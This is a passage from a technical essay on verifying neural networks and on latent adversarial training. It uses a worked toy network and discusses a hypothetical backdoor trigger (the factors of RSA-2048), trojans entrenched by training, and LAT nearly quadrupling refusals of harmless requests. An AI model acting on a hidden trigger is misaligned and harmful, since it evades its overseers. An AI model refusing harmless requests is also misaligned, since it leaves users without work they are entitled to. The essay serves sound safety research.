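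This suggests testing a latent failure by shrinking the perturbation to the size of changes that real prompts cause and checking whether the failure persists. If it doesn't persist, it could still be real. When Shih and colleagues copied the state from the correct prompt into a single layer, at the last token only, this also had almost no effect. That state is reachable, and the prompt that produces it does produce the behaviour. The behaviour must also depend on states at other positions or layers, so an adversary who changes one state at a time can miss a real failure.

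Other interventions stay much closer to natural states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered states in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long, which is within the normal variation between prompts. Passing such a check makes a failure more credible, but it doesn't show that the state is reachable. On the small network, the state (0.54, 0) would pass this check, because it points in the same direction as the reachable state (0.5, 0) and is 1.08 times as long. Its score of 0.54 is above V, but no input produces it.

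### Splitting the problem

If running the network on the suspect input doesn't confirm the failure, a convex verifier can tighten the relaxation. Branch-and-bound does this by dividing the problem into cases that together cover every allowed input. On the small network, we can split at x = 0, where the first ReLU switches on.

For x between −1 and 0, both units are off. The score is exactly 0.

For x between 0 and 1, the first unit is always on, so h₁ = x with no relaxation. The second unit can still be on or off, but its triangle requires h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x − 0.5. The score is therefore at most

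x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

which peaks at 0.5 when x = 0.5. The larger of the two bounds, 0.5, holds for all of X. The split has lowered the bound from 0.75 to the true V, and the network now has a certificate at T = 0.6.

The choice of split matters because splitting at x = −0.5 instead leaves the first unit undecided on the right-hand side, where its upper line becomes (x + 0.5)/1.5. The bound falls only to 0.667, which is still above T. The relaxed failure gives a good hint about which unit to split. At x = 0.5 the relaxation gives the hidden state (0.75, 0) and the real network gives (0.5, 0), so all the error is in the first unit. Splitting a unit removes its relaxation error, which *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines as the area between the bounding lines and the true ReLU graph.

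We could also split the second unit, at x = 0.5. Above 0.5 both units are on, and the score is 1 − x, which is at most 0.5. Below 0.5 the second unit is off, but the first is still undecided. If we keep its old upper line, (x + 1)/2, the bound stays at 0.75. If we recompute the line for the smaller range, it becomes (x + 1)/3, and the bound is 0.5. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) recommends recomputing ranges after a split for this reason, but warns that the gain isn't proportional to the number of ranges recomputed. Each recomputation takes time that the verifier could spend on more splits.

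Splitting the input range works well with one input, but with 3,072 inputs, halving each range once would produce 2^3072 cases. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore splits only on ReLUs, which is far more efficient with many inputs. The number of cases can still double with every undecided unit, but one split often decides other units too. On the small network, the case x ≤ 0 fixes both the first and second units. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes how verifiers use these additional fixed units to avoid unnecessary branching.

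### Refining a simplified network

Another method is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, used in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022). The verifier merges similar neurons to get a smaller network, then tries to prove that network safe. Because the smaller network's score is never below the original's, a proof also covers the original. If the verifier finds a failing input instead, it runs the original network on that input. If the original also fails, the search ends. Otherwise, the merging went too far, so the verifier undoes some of it and tries again.

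Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the score

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

which equals the difference between the inputs and never exceeds 1. Since neither input is negative, we can replace each unit with ReLU(x₁ + x₂) without lowering the score anywhere. The merged network scores 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which reaches 4 at (1, 1). With T = 1.5 this looks like a bad failure, but the original network scores 0 at (1, 1). Separating the two units again removes the failure.

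A network can have thousands of neurons, so refinement needs a way to choose which merged ones to separate. One rule in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses the spurious input to find the neuron whose value, multiplied by the weight on its connection, has changed most because of the merging. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the loop must end, because enough refinement restores the original network, although the merging has saved nothing if refinement has to go that far.

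Refinement can also stop without an answer. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) takes each region of outputs where the relaxed network appears to fail and tries to prove that no allowed input leads there. Regions it has ruled out can be used to shrink the others. If it reaches its limit with a region left over, it returns "unknown". Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that finding the tightest possible relaxation of a whole network is as hard as the original problem, so every practical verifier needs a limit of this kind.

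### Why a ball of hidden states is hard to refine

All these procedures begin with a set that contains every real run of the network, and they remove only what no real run can produce. A LAT ball, however, may leave out some real runs, and removing unreachable states can't restore them. On the small network, removing the states with negative coordinates from the ball of radius 0.4 lowers its maximum from 0.894 to 0.4, at (0.4, 0). No valid refinement can lower it further, because the input x = 0.4 produces that state. This maximum is still below V, which is 0.5, because the ball never included (0.5, 0).

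A ball of radius 1.118 contains every reachable state. Removing negative coordinates lowers the maximum over it from 2.5 to 1.118, and adding the triangle constraints and splitting at zero would lower it to 0.5. But the verifier's methods would then give that bound without the ball. In general, safely removing part of a ball requires proving that no input leads there, which is itself a verification problem for the first part of the network. Current verifiers can't solve that problem for a language model at useful scale. Reducing the radius until the failures disappear avoids the proof, but it may also discard reachable states.

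A verbal description can be split into cases that together cover it. For example, "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" could become "... in a conversation about cryptography" and "... in any other setting". A ReLU becomes linear when it is split, which makes the next calculation exact, but an overseer still has to judge each narrower description and may be no more accurate than on the broad one. Repeated splitting also can't produce an input that someone can run, because nobody knows the factors.

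### Keeping the adversary near realistic states

If nobody can refine the ball, a researcher might still steer the adversary towards plausible states. Jermyn's limits on the adversary and Casper and colleagues' clipping are simple ways to do this. Recent LAT work often keeps the plain ball. Duddu and He, for example, use a radius of 2.0 at four depths in each of three models from different developers.

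Work on steering has produced more careful restrictions. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) splits a steering vector into parts inside and outside the model's usual activation space, and tries to minimise the outside part. It learns the usual space from the hidden states of 500 prompts.

A straight line between two reachable states can pass through unreachable ones, because the reachable states can form a curved or bent set. On the small network, the reachable states run from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) and then turn towards (1, 0.5). If we steer straight from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), every state in between is unreachable and scores exactly 0, so we miss the peak of 0.5 at the bend. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language model whose hidden states encode an estimate of a number. Steering in a straight line pushed the model's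 predictions away from the intended distribution, while following a curve fitted to real states kept them much closer to it.

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) learn the shape of the set from data by training a diffusion model on one billion hidden states from web text. To correct a steered state, they add noise to it and use the diffusion model to remove it, which moves the state back towards natural ones. At the same steering strength, the language model wrote more fluently with this correction. A LAT adversary could apply the same correction after each gradient step, and the failures it found would then look more like something a prompt might cause.

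But the correction could also hide the failures that matter most. No web page contains the factors of RSA-2048, so all one billion training states would have the trigger switched off. If the adversary switches it on, the diffusion model may treat the change as noise and undo it. The subspace learned from 500 prompts has the same weakness. Measures of overall quality wouldn't reveal the problem either. Luo and colleagues use the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of states. For Llama 8B, the distance was 5.93 between generated and real states and 2.60 between two samples of real states. A state that occurs once in a billion tokens would barely affect either number. Restricting the adversary to typical states therefore reduces spurious failures but makes containment less likely.

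### Training the failure away

Training on relaxed failures removes the need to decide which of them are real. LAT trains on the states its adversary finds, and certified training minimises a relaxed upper bound. But the network must then also behave well in situations that never occur.

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, measured this drop in accuracy for image classifiers. They compared adversarial training with four certified methods and attacked every network with AutoAttack, a strong set of standard attacks. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, converted from errors to accuracies. Of the four certified methods, it includes the one that did best under attack at each size of change.

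| Largest change to each colour value | Ordinary accuracy: adversarial / certified training | Accuracy under attack: adversarial / certified training |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83% / about two thirds | 62.2% / 57.3% |
| 4/255 | 81% / 55% | 49.4% / 41.5% |
| 8/255 | 76% / 46% | 30.2% / 32.5% |

At the two smaller sizes, certified training made the networks less accurate on ordinary pictures and easier to attack. The gap was wider when the limit applied to the total length of the change instead of to each value separately. With a total length of up to 36/255, accuracy under attack was 70.2% after adversarial training and 55.3% after the best certified method. These figures may somewhat favour adversarial training, because an attack can miss failures and so gives only an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

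Certified training, however, was slightly ahead under attack at 8/255, and it did better on handwritten digits when the limit applied to each pixel. With changes of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacks caused errors on 32.1% of the digits after adversarial training and 10.4% after training with interval bounds. After training with Wong and Kolter's tighter relaxation, the error rate was 80.6%, so a tighter relaxation doesn't always make a better training target.

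De Bartolomeis and colleagues looked for the causes on an artificial task, telling apart points on two concentric spheres. The gap grew when the allowed changes were larger, when they were more likely to point towards the boundary between the classes, and when the spheres were closer together. With closer spheres, it reached 30 percentage points for ordinary error and 35 for error under attack. All three conditions increased the number of units that could be either on or off, which is where convex relaxations are loose. A loose region can extend past the correct boundary, and training then penalises the network for classifying the other side correctly. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody can change the number of undecided units while keeping everything else the same.

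Certified training has improved since then. At 2/255, the classifier that Kaulen trained for the 2026 verification competition matches the ordinary accuracy of the adversarially trained network in the table, and its certified accuracy of 66.04% is higher than the older network's accuracy under attack. At 8/255, Kaulen's classifier has a certified accuracy of 35.49%, compared with the older network's 30.2% under attack, but its ordinary accuracy is still 19 points lower. The 2023 comparison used a fairly small network, and a larger one with adversarial training would probably score higher.

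One reason for the progress is that newer methods give spurious failures less weight. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues) describes training objectives that lie between a certified bound and the result of an attack. On the small network, a successful attack gives 0.5 and the interval bound is 1. With a weight of 0.2 on the bound, the training target is 0.6, so the gap between the bound and the truth has much less influence.

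### How much caution a network can afford

Whether training away spurious failures does harm depends on how much room the task leaves. Suppose the score of the small network is also a useful output, and training can change only the weight w on its first hidden unit:

s(x) = w·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

For w between 0 and 2, the true maximum is 0.5w, the triangle bound is 0.75w, and the interval bound is w. A certificate at T = 0.6 therefore requires w to be at most 1.2 with an exact verifier, 0.8 with the triangle relaxation, and 0.6 with intervals.

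If the task needs an output of at least 0.2 at x = 0.5, then w must be at least 0.4, and all three methods can certify a network that meets this requirement. If it needs 0.35, w must be at least 0.7. The triangle relaxation can still certify some of these networks, but interval bounds can't certify any. If it needs 0.5, some networks that meet the requirement are safe, but only the exact verifier can certify them.

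Over-caution is therefore acceptable when a network can satisfy the property with room to spare, which is most likely when the property forbids something the task never requires. No ordinary request needs a model to misbehave when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Training it to ignore that switch should do little harm to its performance, even if the adversary flips the switch in thousands of unrealistic ways. The same applies to Hubinger's narrow sense of "unacceptable", which doesn't count honest mistakes.

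Training on relaxed failures does much more harm when harmful and harmless cases lie close together. A chemistry student and a poisoner may ask nearly the same question, which may be partly why targeted LAT nearly quadrupled refusals of harmless requests in Chen and colleagues' tests. More training on the same failures would not fix this, because that training teaches the model to refuse in those cases. A developer would have to change the set or the definition of failure.

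Before choosing a radius, a developer can train at several and measure ordinary accuracy, refusals of harmless requests, and resistance to attacks on real inputs at each one. If a larger radius reduces usefulness without improving that resistance, the extra caution probably isn't helping much. Resistance to perturbations inside the ball is a poor substitute for this check, since LAT made a planted trojan more entrenched in some of Casper and colleagues' runs.
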